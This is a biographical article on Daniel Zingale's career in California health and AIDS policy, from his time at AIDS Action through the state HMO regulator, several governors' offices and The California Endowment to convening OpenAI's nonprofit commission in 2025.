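# Daniel Zingale: a career in California public affairs and the OpenAI nonprofit commission

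## AIDS advocacy and Governor Davis's administration, to 2005

Daniel Zingale is a health and HIV/AIDS advocate from Sacramento who has worked for three California governors, Gray Davis, Arnold Schwarzenegger and Gavin Newsom, and for The California Endowment, a large health foundation. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named him convener of a temporary commission of four advisors, who had 90 days to submit findings to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (OpenAI, 2025).

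That nonprofit is a charity, founded in 2015, that oversees OpenAI's business and has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. According to Reuters, OpenAI outlined a plan in December 2024 to ease its nonprofit parent's restrictions on the business by turning it into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. A charity holds its assets for a public purpose and has no shareholders to object if they are misused, so under American law each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had power over OpenAI's restructuring.

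### AIDS Action and the needle-exchange decision

Sources give few dates for Zingale's early career. He worked for Davis in the state controller's office, which Davis headed from 1987 to 1995 according to Ballotpedia's *Gray Davis*. He was also managing director of government relations at the American Psychological Association and held a senior post at the Human Rights Campaign, a national gay and lesbian civil rights organization. The Advocate's *Gay man tapped to serve as California cabinet secretary* (January 2003) gives his title there as "public policy director", while Capitol Weekly's *No. 13* (2019) gives "political director". Neither article dates the post, but it presumably ended by early 1997, because by that April Zingale was running AIDS Action, a Washington group that lobbied for local organizations caring for people with HIV.

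The dates of Zingale's time at AIDS Action are firmer. GayToday's *AIDS Action Exec Blasts Complacency Due to New Drugs* (1997) identifies him as executive director, and *Milestones* (2000), in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, describes a three-year tenure ending in December 1999. A later issue of POZ puts his departure in January 2000. Davis announced Zingale's next job in early December, so the two dates may mark the announcement and his last day at work.

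Zingale took over at an awkward moment for an AIDS lobbyist. New drug combinations were cutting the death rate, and with it, potentially, the sense of emergency on which federal money depended. Before a House appropriations subcommittee in April 1997 he turned the good news into an argument for spending more. Earlier investment had produced the hope, he said, and further investment might bring "a true end to the AIDS epidemic sooner than anyone believed possible." The request was specific:

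- $134.5 million more for AIDS research at the National Institutes of Health
- $393.9 million more for the Ryan White CARE Act, which pays for medical and social services
- $212 million more for prevention and education at the Centers for Disease Control
- $140 million more for the prevention and treatment of drug abuse

That comes to about $880 million above the previous year's budget.

The fight over needle exchange put Zingale in the national papers. Needle exchange programs give drug users clean syringes in return for used ones so that they do not pass on HIV by sharing. Congress had barred federal money for the programs since the late 1980s, and in September 1997 the House also voted to take away the health secretary's authority to declare that they worked. A similar measure failed in the Senate. Under the compromise that followed, according to City Limits, the secretary kept the authority,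 but the programs could not receive federal money before March 31, 1998.

Section 505 of Public Law 105-78, which the U.S. Congress enacted that November, forbade any use of the act's funds to distribute needles for injecting illegal drugs. Section 506 then allowed exchange projects after the March date on two conditions. Donna Shalala, the secretary of Health and Human Services, had to determine that such projects were effective in preventing the spread of HIV and did not encourage illegal drug use, and each project had to operate under criteria that she established.

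On April 20, 1998, Shalala announced her determination that needle exchange programs "can be an effective part of a comprehensive strategy" against HIV transmission and do not encourage drug use (HHS, 1998). According to the same release, the restriction on federal funding remained, and there were not yet any criteria for using the money. Communities that wanted needle exchange would have to pay for it themselves, as programs in 28 states already did with state, local or private funds.

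In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Decision Against Funding Needle Plan Draws Fire*, Zingale compared the decision to "acknowledging the world is not flat, then refusing to fund Columbus' voyage." *NEEDLE EXCHANGE I*, California Healthline's digest of the next day's press, quotes the line from a wire story in slightly different words, which suggests that Zingale had prepared it and used it with more than one reporter. *Shalala Shuffle* (Roehr, 1998) quotes a plainer version, in which Zingale called it "unconscionable" to admit that the programs save lives and then "turn their backs on people who are in need."

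Both remarks attack the weak point of the decision. Shalala had accepted the AIDS groups' whole factual case, so they did not have to argue about studies and could focus on the refusal to act on the evidence. Other critics were harsher than Zingale that week. R. Scott Hitt, who chaired the president's own advisory council on HIV/AIDS, told Roehr that the decision was hypocrisy at best and a lie at worst, and the founder of *POZ* blamed Clinton and Shalala by name for infections in women and newborns.

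Some of the anger came from the last-minute reversal. According to the Washington Post's *Puncturing an AIDS Initiative at Last Minute* (1998), officials at the department and the White House had told AIDS activists to expect good news that Monday. Shalala had a press release ready, along with talking points that called the evidence "airtight". Shortly before nine that morning, the White House chief of staff, Erskine Bowles, called to tell her that President Clinton had changed his mind. Clinton had made the decision on the flight home from a summit in Chile. On the way there, his drug-policy director, Barry McCaffrey, had argued against funding.

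Rahm Emanuel, a senior adviser to Clinton, defended the decision to the *Los Angeles Times*, saying that Congress would have voted the funding down at once and that the fight would have frightened off local sponsors. According to a California Healthline digest of *New York Times* reporting, advisers also worried that Republicans might strip all federal money from any group that handed out needles, including money for its other work. AIDS Action represented the kind of organization that could have lost this money, but Zingale still attacked the decision.

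Events in Congress partly supported Emanuel. Within days, Republicans introduced a bill for a permanent ban. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Prohibiting the Expenditure of Federal Funds for Distribution of Needles or Syringes* (1998), the bill's sponsor, Gerald Solomon, recalled that the House had backed a ban by 266 to 158 the year before. The White House (1998) opposed the new bill as "unnecessary and unwarranted", but the House passed it. Some weeks later, the Senate voted 52 to 46 for a similar provision in a tobacco bill, according to *Needle ban could halt some indirect research*. Clinton's retreat had not ended the conflict, but it is less clear that a fight was hopeless. Fifty-two senators are far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though a president can hardly veto a whole spending bill to save one program.

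AIDS Action had critics within its own constituency. POZ's *21st Century Fox*, an August 2000 profile of Zingale's successor, credits the group with successful lobbying for wider Medicaid coverage and for disability benefits for people who return to work. But Mario Cooper, a former chair of its board, said that under Zingale it "was trying to be an extension of the Human Rights Campaign" and avoided conflict to stay on good terms with others. Other critics in the article faulted the group for chasing federal money for its members, for staying out of the fight over cheap generic AIDS drugs for poor countries, and for publicly criticizing the demonstrations that moved the White House on that issue. The profile is favorable to Zingale's successor and may overstate the weaknesses of the previous leadership. Zingale's sharp language in April 1998 doesn't fit Cooper's description well, but criticizing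 a decision afterward is different from applying pressure beforehand, and Cooper was describing the group's habits over three years.

### The health-plan regulator

In December 1999 Davis, by then governor, chose Zingale as the first director of a new state agency to regulate health maintenance organizations (HMOs). An HMO receives a fixed payment for each member and provides or arranges that member's care, so it has a reason to limit costs and, critics say, to withhold care. California was the largest HMO market in the country, and the state's previous HMO regulator, the Department of Corporations, had little medical expertise.

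The choice "puzzled many in the managed-care industry", according to California Healthline's *SACRAMENTO*, which summarized the *Los Angeles Times* report. Most people had expected someone who already knew the industry's troubles. The new director would have to build a bureaucracy from nothing by July 2000, work out how to judge HMOs' benefits and finances, and write financial rules for the hundreds of physician groups that managed care in California depended on. Zingale's experience lobbying Congress for AIDS money did not obviously prepare him to write those rules. Davis's spokesman, Michael Bustamante, replied that the governor wanted good care delivered in a way that made business sense for the HMOs, and that Zingale "knows how to merge the two together," but the digest includes no example of Zingale doing so.

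Consumer advocates welcomed the appointment. Peter Lee, who ran the Center for Health Care Rights in Los Angeles, called it "a fantastic appointment for consumers" and pointed to Zingale's years in the controller's office, which gave patients' advocates someone with direct access to the governor. *POZ* described Zingale as "hand-picked" by a longtime associate. The personal tie, which Lee welcomed, is part of the explanation for the appointment.

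The agency, soon called the Department of Managed Health Care, licenses health plans and enforces the state's health-plan act of 1975. It monitors plans' solvency, takes complaints that members could not resolve with their plans, and can impose fines. A patient whose plan refuses a treatment can ask the department for a review by doctors independent of the plan. If they side with the patient, the plan must authorize the treatment.

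It was unclear at first how far these powers extended into medicine itself, and the department's longest fight under Zingale was over this question. The case involved Margaret Utterback, a 74-year-old member of Kaiser Permanente, the state's largest HMO. The Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser Will Pay $1-Million Fine for Death* recounts it from state documents. On January 26, 1996, Utterback woke with a pain in her side and called repeatedly before she got an appointment for 4:15 that afternoon. She arrived two hours early, in tears, and asked three times to see the doctor sooner. The doctor saw her at 4:30 and almost immediately diagnosed an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. She reached a hospital an hour later. The aneurysm burst within minutes of her arrival, and she died a day and a half later.

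The Department of Corporations imposed the first fine on Kaiser, $1 million, in May 2000, and Zingale's new department inherited the case. In February 2001 his department raised the fine to $1.1 million, citing the deaths of two more Kaiser members from undiagnosed aneurysms. Both patients were on Medicare, the federal program for older people, and Kaiser argued that a state regulator should not have cited their deaths. A federal court ordered Zingale to appear in Los Angeles that December to answer a contempt charge, as KFF Health News' *California Department of Managed Health Care Director To Face Contempt Charges* reported. Judge Ronald Lew then denied Kaiser's request to find Zingale in contempt.

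In a state hearing early in 2002, the department also dropped its claims about ambulance services at Kaiser's emergency room in Hayward and about the telephone center through which patients made appointments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Several Claims Against Kaiser Dropped by State*. It kept its central accusations that Kaiser had failed to make care readily accessible and to provide it continuously.

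In May 2002 an administrative law judge, Michael Cohn, struck down the fine. California Healthline's *Citing Need for Patient Protection, Zingale Rejects Dismissal of Fine* reported that Cohn read the 1975 act as letting regulators oversee health plans' finances but not the quality of members' care, and that he instead proposed a $25,000 fine for Kaiser's failure to follow the state's grievance process. Under that reading, the department could have punished a plan for mishandling a complaint about a death but not for the delays that came before it.

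Zingale overruled the judge. State law allowed this because the director had the final decision within the department. He argued that Cohn's reading would have gutted the state's patient-protection laws. He also dropped the two Medicare patients from the case and cut the fine back to $1 million. An outsider might fairly be uneasy that the head of the agency that brought the case also made the final decision on it. Cutting the fine at least removed the part that had been hardest to defend.

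Kaiser paid the $1 million fine later that year, under a new chief executive. It conceded that the state had authority to discipline it but denied that its system of care was flawed. Zingale called the fine the state's largest against a full-service HMO and said that "the debts to society are being paid." The fine came to about 16 cents for each of Kaiser's 6.3 million California members, so the money can't have mattered much. The concession mattered more, because Kaiser had until then maintained that the department had no right to oversee the quality of its medical care. Zingale shares credit for it with the earlier regulator and Utterback's daughter, Terry Preston. The regulator set the amount that Kaiser finally paid, and Preston campaigned for four years to hold Kaiser responsible and chose not to sue. Zingale kept pursuing the case after a judge had reduced it to a paperwork offense.

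### Cabinet secretary and the farm labor board

Davis made Zingale his cabinet secretary in January 2003 to replace Susan Kennedy, whom he had appointed to the Public Utilities Commission. The Advocate reported that the job made Zingale the highest-ranking gay man ever to serve in a California governor's administration. It also quoted the *Los Angeles Times*, which had called him "an effective, thoughtful regulator" in his role as the department's first director, an appointment that had looked odd to the industry three years earlier.

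The Advocate described Zingale's new job as one that "oversees" all the state's agencies and departments. In 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *Davis Advisor Named to Lead Shriver's Staff* called it the link between the governor's office and the state bureaucracy, which sounds closer to the daily work of carrying the governor's wishes to the departments and bringing their problems back. Zingale wrote to the department's staff and supporters on January 14 of "the challenging days ahead."

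In July 2003 the secretary of state certified a Republican-led petition to remove Davis, who had won reelection less than a year before. Proctor (2003), in *Recall election set for Oct. 7*, noted that Davis was only the second governor in the nation's history to face a recall election. During the eleven-week campaign, Zingale, as cabinet secretary, was helping to run a government whose performance was the main theme of Davis's opponents. Schwarzenegger, the Republican who won, had held Davis up as the symbol of ineffectual government. None of this coverage credits Zingale with a particular decision during the recall. Voters removed Davis on October 7, and Schwarzenegger took office on November 17.

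Davis appointed Zingale to the Agricultural Labor Relations Board on November 12, five days before the handover. The date comes from the board's *Report to the Legislature* for the three fiscal years to June 2005. The seat paid $114,000 a year, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Zingale still held it after Davis left office, and the board's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2003) show Zingale present on December 3.

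California set up the board in 1975 to give farmworkers the right to organize, which federal labor law does not give them. The governor appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. A separately appointed general counsel investigates complaints of unfair practices by growers or unions and decides which to prosecute. Judges hear those cases, and the board reviews their decisions much as an appeals court would. The board also runs union elections, which must happen quickly because a harvest crew may be gone in a few weeks. The law allows seven days from a petition, or 48 hours if the workers are on strike.

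Zingale joined the board just as it was trying out the largest change to farm bargaining since 1975. Under a law in force from January 2003, a mediator could write a contract when a grower and a certified union could not agree on one. The board had imposed a contract on the Hess Collection Winery in October, before Zingale arrived, and Hess went to the state court of appeal two days after his appointment. A second case involved Pictsweet Mushroom Farms and the United Farm Workers, the union co-founded by Dolores Huerta, who was later one of the four advisors on OpenAI's commission. The two sides reached their own agreement during mediation, and it became final in February 2004. The following month the board allowed unclaimed awards collected before 2002 to go into a fund for farmworkers whose employers could not pay what they owed.

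These were acts of a five-member body with a modest workload. Over the three fiscal years the agency received 456 charges of unfair practices, but the board issued only 14 decisions and 41 administrative orders, some of them before Zingale joined. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that Zingale had also been an unpaid political advisor to the state controller, Steve Westly, a leading contender for the Democratic nomination to run against Schwarzenegger in 2006. In 2005 Zingale announced that he would resign from the board to become chief of staff to Schwarzenegger's wife, Maria Shriver.

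## From Schwarzenegger's office to philanthropy and consulting, 2005 to early 2025

In September 2005 Zingale returned to the governor's offices, where many of his new colleagues were Republicans who had campaigned to remove his former boss, Davis. Shriver was a Democrat and had already hired other Democrats, so the appointment was less unusual in her office than it would have been in Schwarzenegger's. Schwarzenegger said in a statement that he looked forward to working with Zingale. Davis told the Los Angeles Times that Zingale's views would not often prevail, but that the Democratic agenda was "in safer hands with Dan inside the administration rather than outside." Zingale expected no awkwardness and said that his best jobs had been ones where he "got to rise above the partisan divisions." When asked whether he would vote for Schwarzenegger or Westly in 2006, he did not commit to either.

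Zingale and the governor openly disagreed about same-sex marriage. The Legislature had just passed a bill to allow it, and Schwarzenegger had said he would veto the bill. Zingale told the paper that his commitment to equal marriage rights was "a matter of public record" and that he would welcome a dialogue with the governor about it. Schwarzenegger vetoed the bill before the end of the month.

### The health plan of 2007

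Zingale had much more influence on health insurance. Schwarzenegger was an unlikely sponsor of universal coverage. In 2006 he had vetoed a bill for a single-payer system, in which the state would have insured everyone, and called it "socialized medicine." Sacramento News & Review's *Dr. Obama's secret* reports that he changed his mind after his reelection that November. By then Zingale was advising him on health care while still running Shriver's staff.

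California Healthline's *Health Advisers Could Fend Off Criticism of Governor's Reforms* reported that Zingale and Kim Belshé, the state's health and human services secretary, led the team that drew up the plan. Lauer's *Campaign Advocates Health Coverage for Undocumented Immigrants in California*, written years later, calls Zingale the plan's "principal architect". The California Healthline account appeared within weeks of the plan's release and is probably closer to how the work was shared. Zingale recalled that Schwarzenegger insisted on "a hybrid team of conservative Republicans alongside liberal Democrats like me." One of the Republicans, John Ramey, had helped the state chamber of commerce defeat a reform under Davis.

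The plan depended on a bargain with insurers. They would have to sell a policy to anyone, regardless of medical history. On its own, that rule lets people wait until they are ill to buy insurance, and premiums rise as healthy people stay out. So the plan also included an individual mandate, which legally required every resident to have insurance.

Schwarzenegger announced his proposal in January 2007 and spent most of the year bargaining over it. That December he reached a compromise, a bill called ABX1 1, with Fabian Núñez, the Democratic speaker of the Assembly. The table compares the original proposal with the compromise. *The California Universal Coverage Initiative* (American Hospital Association, 2007) summarizes the original, and *California's Near Miss* (Howitt and Miller, 2008) describes the compromise. The poverty level was then about $20,000 a year for a family of four. Medi-Cal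 is California's public insurance for people with low incomes.

| | Governor's proposal, January 2007 | ABX1 1, December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Must have insurance, at minimum a plan with a $5,000 deductible | Nearly all must have insurance; the state enrolls those without it in the cheapest acceptable plan |
| Help for adults | Medi-Cal up to the poverty level, subsidies up to 2.5 times that level | Public coverage up to 2.5 times the poverty level, tax credits for some people up to 4 times |
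| Help for children | Public coverage up to 3 times the poverty level, whatever their immigration status | The same |
| Employers | 4% of payroll from firms with ten or more workers that offer no insurance | 1% to 6.5% of payroll, depending on the firm's size, spent on workers' health care or paid to the state |
| Hospitals and doctors | 4% of hospitals' revenue and 2% of doctors' | 4% of hospitals' revenue, nothing from doctors |

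In early 2007, Zingale defended the mandate in a five-day debate on the *Los Angeles Times* website with Anthony Wright, who ran the consumer group Health Access California. California Healthline's *Advocate, Governor's Aide Square Off on Health Reform* summarizes both sides. Wright objected that people would have to buy coverage "without consideration of ability to pay" and without any guarantee that it was worth having. Zingale answered that universal coverage was impossible without a mandate, which he called more realistic than "simply imposing the entire burden on employers." He had some reason to think so, because Davis had signed a law requiring employers to pay for insurance in 2003, while Zingale was his cabinet secretary, and voters had narrowly overturned it.

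They also differed over undocumented immigrants. Zingale argued that unless everyone had insurance, including these immigrants, the insured would keep paying billions of dollars a year for other people's emergency care. Wright accepted that the uninsured strained the whole system but objected to any suggestion that they did not want coverage or got free care without consequences.

Wright's main objection changed the bill. The final version exempted low-income people from the mandate if the cheapest premium would take more than 5 percent of their income, and Howitt and Miller list Health Access among the groups that the bill's subsidies won over. Hospitals backed the bill too, because they expected to recover some of their losses on uninsured patients. Doctors fought the proposed fee on their revenue until the governor dropped it, but their association still did not support the bill.

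The California Senate's *Comparison of California Health Care Reform Proposals from the 2007-08 Legislative Session* estimates that ABX1 1 would have covered 3.6 million people, about 70 percent of the state's uninsured. The Assembly passed the bill along party lines in December 2007, 46 to 31. Its sponsors could not get the two-thirds majority needed to raise taxes, so they planned to ask voters to approve the funding in November 2008, including a new tobacco tax of $1.75 a pack.

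The bill never got that far, because the Senate Health Committee rejected it on January 28, 2008, by seven votes to one, with three abstentions. Both Democrats and Republicans voted no. According to PBS News Hour's *California Senate Rejects Health Care Reform Bill* (2008), opponents called it too costly for a state with a $14.5 billion deficit. Sheila Kuehl, the committee's Democratic chair, who had written the single-payer bill that Schwarzenegger vetoed, said, "We can't simply say to the people of California, 'Go buy insurance.'"

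Money was certainly part of the reason. Don Perata, the Senate's Democratic leader, had co-sponsored the bill but pulled back once the size of the deficit became clear, and asked the Legislature's budget analyst for a report. The analyst projected that by its fifth year the reform would cost $300 million more than it raised. That is only about 2 percent of the plan's cost, which KFF Health News' *California Health Care Overhaul Legislation Could Fail in Senate Committee on Monday* put at $14 billion. Howitt and Miller write that some observers suspected some Democrats of using the report as an acceptable excuse to drop a bill they already disliked.

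Zingale explained the failure of such plans differently, telling *Sacramento News & Review* that the threat was always selfish lobbying by "those with a financial stake in the status quo." This describes Blue Cross, which opposed the bill and objected to a rule that insurers spend at least 85 percent of premiums on care. It's a bad description of Kuehl, who thought the bill failed the poor, or of the nurses' union, which wanted to replace private insurance. The plan lost the votes it needed on the left partly because Schwarzenegger's team had built it around private insurers, though getting their cooperation was also one of its achievements.

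Zingale stayed on as the governor's senior advisor on health. In August 2008 the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported on a bill to set minimum benefits for individual insurance policies. Schwarzenegger wanted fewer rules for insurers than the Legislature did, and preferred that the bill only sort policies into categories. Zingale, who had left the HMO department five years earlier, spoke for the governor. He said that the market should be "more user-friendly" but warned that too many required benefits could affect prices.

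### The California Endowment

In December 2008 Zingale announced that he would leave in January to become a senior vice president of The California Endowment, in charge of policy and communications, according to California Healthline's *Zingale To Leave Governor's Office for Health Foundation*. A later release from the governor's office dates the move to 2010, but *Sacramento News & Review* was already using his new title in mid-2009. The Endowment is the state's largest private health foundation, and its president then was Robert Ross, later one of the commission's four advisors. In 2010 the foundation was starting Building Healthy Communities, a ten-year, $1 billion program in 14 poor areas of the state.

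Federal tax law penalizes private foundations, unlike unions and trade associations, for spending money to influence legislation, including ballot measures. But the law defines lobbying narrowly. A foundation may publish research, buy advertisements and argue for a broad goal, such as insurance for everyone, as long as it does not take sides on a particular bill. It may also fund groups that lobby, as long as it does not earmark the grants for lobbying. The Endowment's two best-known campaigns followed these rules by promoting an idea and leaving others to lobby for specific bills.

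"Health for All" grew out of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health law, which shared several features with the failed California plan, including an individual mandate. The act barred undocumented immigrants from the new insurance exchanges. In January 2013 the Endowment pledged $225 million to help carry out the law in California, most of it to enroll newly eligible people and ensure there were enough primary care doctors to treat them. Some of the money would go to exploring care for the people the act left out. In KPBS's *Calif. Endowment Announces Funding To Help Undocumented Get Health Care* (2013), Zingale said that the exclusion "tilted too far into politics and away from the public health." He had argued in 2007 mainly from the cost to everyone else, but now stressed that disease affects people regardless of immigration status.

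Pete Nuñez, chair of the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration, told KPBS that he could accept the Endowment spending its own money this way, but not if the pledge was "parlayed into taxpayer support." Zingale did not rule out a broader effort and said the Endowment hoped every Californian would eventually have "secure coverage."

The campaign began in late 2013 with television advertisements and billboards, which Lauer noted were not tied to any bill or ballot measure. They showed real people, mostly young professionals and students. The most prominent was Sergio Garcia, a 36-year-old who had passed the bar exam but could not practice law because he had no green card. Zingale said the aim was to start a conversation, and added that "no one thinks we're going to deport these people." That was too hopeful even then, since Steve Li, one of the students who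 appeared at the launch, was fighting a federal attempt to deport him.

Over the next decade the state did most of what the campaign had asked for. It opened Medi-Cal to undocumented children in 2016, to young adults in 2020 and, in 2024, to everyone who met the income limit. The Legislature's budget analyst had estimated that the last step would reach 700,000 people and cost $2.2 billion a year, according to Public News Service (2022). Nuñez had warned about this taxpayer support. About 530,000 undocumented Californians still had no access to full coverage because their incomes were above the limit, according to the California Immigrant Policy Center's *Health4All Bill*.

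It is hard to say how much of this the Endowment caused. The California Endowment's *24 Years of Planting Change*, a tribute to Ross's time as president, says that many people see the campaign's impact as "enormous". But Schwarzenegger's plan had included undocumented children in 2007, six years before the first billboard, and the Assembly had voted for it. Other groups and sympathetic legislators also pressed for each expansion. By 2019 Zingale was working for the governor who extended coverage to young adults, which makes the foundation's influence even harder to separate from the state's own politics. The advertisements' most likely effect was to make it safer to vote for a policy that many Democrats already favored.

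The "Schools Not Prisons" campaign took the Endowment further from medicine. Mary Lou Fulton, who directed the foundation's Healthy California initiative, said the campaign grew out of conversations in poor communities, starting in 2010, that showed the foundation how much punishment and imprisonment affected people's health. In 2016 the Endowment sponsored a free tour of 11 hip-hop and R&B concerts to argue for spending on schools and health instead of prisons. About 5,000 to 6,000 people had attended by the time the tour reached its last stop, according to Youth Today's *As California Concert Tour Ends, Local Work on SchoolsNotPrisons Continues*. The Endowment helps fund Youth Today.

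Fulton said the foundation was not lobbying for particular bills, but almost all the local groups on the tour were its grantees, and they were free to campaign for specific measures. One of them, the Youth Justice Coalition, had worked on a bill, signed that September, to notify people when the police added them to a gang database and let them appeal. In Fresno, another group collected signatures for changes to school discipline. In San Bernardino, a faith-based organization registered almost 2,000 voters in the days around the concert.

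The Endowment's *24 Years of Planting Change* credits this work with a 50 percent fall in school suspensions statewide. It includes no comparison that separates the campaign's effect from the effects of new state rules or districts' own decisions, and a few dozen concerts cannot explain much of so large a drop. It also does not give the campaign's cost.

Zingale's part is clearer in the health campaign, for which he was the usual spokesman. In coverage of the concerts, Fulton spoke for the foundation. Sacramento Advocates, the lobbying firm Zingale later joined, says in *Daniel Zingale, Strategic Advisor* that he launched both. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits his job, since he was in charge of communications.

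### Newsom's office

In November 2018, two weeks after Gavin Newsom won the governorship, the news site CalMatters published an open letter that few people looking for a job would have written. Zingale (2018), in *A very open letter to Gov.-elect Gavin Newsom*, offered 18 "disruptive ideas". Some were serious policy:

- appoint a surgeon general for California
- close a state prison
- open a public university inland, somewhere like Stockton
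- make Medi-Cal available to all eligible residents regardless of immigration status
- execute no one

Others were for fun, such as a taco truck at the Capitol steps and a Halloween haunted house in the Governor's Mansion, and the letter ended by advising Newsom to moisturize.

Zingale later said he had written it believing he "was done working for governors." Newsom liked it, and on December 13 his team announced Zingale as senior adviser on strategy and communications, in charge of the office that handled the governor's messages and dealings with the public. The Bay Area Reporter noted that Maricela Rodriguez, the Endowment's director of strategic communications, moved with him.

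In the Los Angeles Times' *One of California's longest-serving political hands is retiring* (2020), an interview from his last weeks in the job, Zingale said that Newsom had enacted most of the column's 18 ideas in the first year. His examples support a smaller claim, because he named only about half of the ideas and several of those had only begun. Newsom had appointed a surgeon general and halted executions, and the taco truck had come. But the prison closure and the Stockton university were still plans, and the Medi-Cal expansion had reached only young adults. Even so, this was remarkable progress on ideas from a newspaper column, though Newsom may well have intended some of them anyway.

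The hardest negotiation that year was over when police may shoot. Assemblywoman Shirley Weber's bill, AB 392, proposed to allow deadly force only when it was "necessary", while existing law allowed it when it was "reasonable". Black Lives Matter and other activists supported the bill after Sacramento officers killed Stephon Clark, mistaking the cellphone he was holding for a gun. Police groups said it would let others second-guess officers' split-second decisions.

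In May 2019 the police groups dropped their opposition, the day after Newsom urged them in a private meeting to settle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Police use-of-force bill advances after California law enforcement agrees to changes* (2019), the bill kept the word "necessary" but lost its definition and an explicit requirement that officers exhaust other options first. It still allowed investigators to consider what an officer did leading up to a shooting. The police also received more money and training. Clark's brother Stevante called the result "watered down" but said that "at least we are getting something done." Black Lives Matter had withdrawn its support by the time Newsom signed the bill that summer. Dolores Huerta attended the signing.

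*Capitol Weekly* credits Zingale with helping to negotiate the agreement among police, lawmakers and the families of people police had shot. The *Times of San Diego* says only that Newsom's staff helped broker it, and the *Los Angeles Times* gives most of the credit to the governor and legislative leaders. Zingale was probably one of several aides involved, and it isn't clear which of the concessions, if any, were his work.

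Zingale announced his retirement in January 2020 and left the following month. In his retirement interview, he said he was proudest of his part in bringing California closer to universal health coverage. He also said that the best policy comes "from the people rather than originating with the politicians." When protesters came to the governor's office, he said, he tried to go out and hear them, because people who had traveled to Sacramento deserved "a good listen". Neither the interview nor the open letter to Newsom mentions artificial intelligence.

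### After the Capitol

In 2020, soon after Zingale retired, Newsom appointed him to the Delta Stewardship Council, a state body that tries to protect both California's water supply and the ecosystem of the Delta, where the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet. The governor chooses four of its seven members. Newsom reappointed Zingale in March 2024, at a salary of $55,738, for a term that runs to February 2028.

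By 2022 Zingale was taking part in California 100, a project on the state's long-term future. In the retirement interview he had complained that politicians find it hard to look 10 or 20 years ahead, because someone else will hold their seat by then. Capitol Weekly's *Dan Zingale looks ahead* reports that, more than a decade after leaving Schwarzenegger's staff, he helped the former governor promote a video message to the Russian people about the war in Ukraine.

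The same year, he joined Sacramento Advocates, a long-established lobbying firm, as a part-time strategic advisor. *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 3.5.24* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists the position as current, so he was advising a lobbying firm while he sat on a state council. The firm's biography describes him as having worked "to open the doors of influence to those who have been shut out."

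## How Zingale came to convene OpenAI's commission, January to July 2025

Zingale's work with OpenAI began with a dispute over who would control the company. Since 2019 OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit company that answered to the nonprofit's board and capped what investors could earn. On December 27, 2024, it published a plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control and hold shares that could fund charitable work.

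OpenAI wanted the change to raise money. It later told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary equity. Those who did invest had done so on the condition that it restructure soon. Bonta had been investigating the company since about the spring of 2024, according to his office's announcement of the eventual settlement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Rivals were also pressing him. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta wrote to Bonta on December 12, warning that startups might use a charity's tax status until they began to make money.

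Twenty-seven California foundations and nonprofits asked Bonta on January 29, 2025, to go to court to stop the restructuring. Their letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*, argued that the plan violated California's law of charitable trusts. The coalition read Delaware law as allowing only shareholders to sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to its mission, and so considered that duty almost impossible to enforce.

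The letter's main precedent came from California health care. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary. The attorney general and the Department of Corporations, the HMO regulator that Zingale's department later replaced, pressed Blue Cross to fund two independent foundations with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. One was The California Endowment, Zingale's former employer. The Endowment existed because of the kind of intervention the coalition wanted from Bonta, and its president, Brenda Solorzano, signed the letter.

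OpenAI announced in early April that it would set up a commission to advise on its nonprofit's philanthropy. According to McKay's *OpenAI Forms Expert Commission to Shape Its Nonprofit Future Amid For-Profit Transition*, OpenAI promised to name the members that month and wanted findings within 90 days. The schedule was tight because OpenAI had to complete its restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group.

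On April 9 or 10 (accounts differ), more than 50 organizations filed a petition asking Bonta to block the restructuring and to have the nonprofit's assets valued and distributed to charities fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI named Zingale and the four advisors on April 15.

OpenAI can't have created the commission in response to the petition, because it had announced the commission before the petition arrived. But the January letter had said a formal complaint would follow soon, so OpenAI knew when it chose its advisors that much of California's nonprofit world was organizing against the plan.

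### The convener and the advisors

Dolores Huerta, the best known of the four advisors, had turned 95 the week before. She co-founded the United Farm Workers in 1962 and started a foundation in 2002 that trains community organizers. Robert Ross had recently retired after more than two decades as president of The California Endowment. Monica Lozano, a former publisher of the Spanish-language newspaper *La Opinión*, had run the College Futures Foundation and chaired the University of California's Board of Regents. Jack Oliver, a lawyer and longtime Republican fundraiser, had co-chaired the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group associated with the singer Bono.

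Ross had led the foundation throughout Zingale's years there. Huerta's union had a case before the farm labor board while Zingale was a member, and Huerta attended the 2019 signing of the police-shootings bill that Newsom's aides helped negotiate. OpenAI's biographies show no comparable tie between Zingale and Lozano or Oliver. The commission's mix of a labor leader and a Republican fundraiser resembles the bipartisan team Zingale had worked with on Schwarzenegger's health plan.

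Some of the advisors' former institutions were on the other side of the dispute. The Weingart Foundation, which Lozano once chaired, had signed the January letter along with the Endowment. *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (Goldman, 2025), published in *Fortune*, noted that Lozano also sat on Apple's board. OpenAI's letter to Bonta mentions the seat but describes Apple only as "a Fortune 50 technology company."

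OpenAI did not say in its announcement who had recruited Zingale. Politico apparently did, in an August 2025 investigation of the company's political hiring in California. Awesome Capital's *Sam Altman Quietly Taps Top Democrat Operatives To Help ChatGPT Plot For-Profit* (2025), a blog's hostile summary of that investigation, attributes the choice to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had handled scandals for the Clinton White House. The summary adds that Zingale was "not an official employee", which could describe either a paid contractor or a volunteer.

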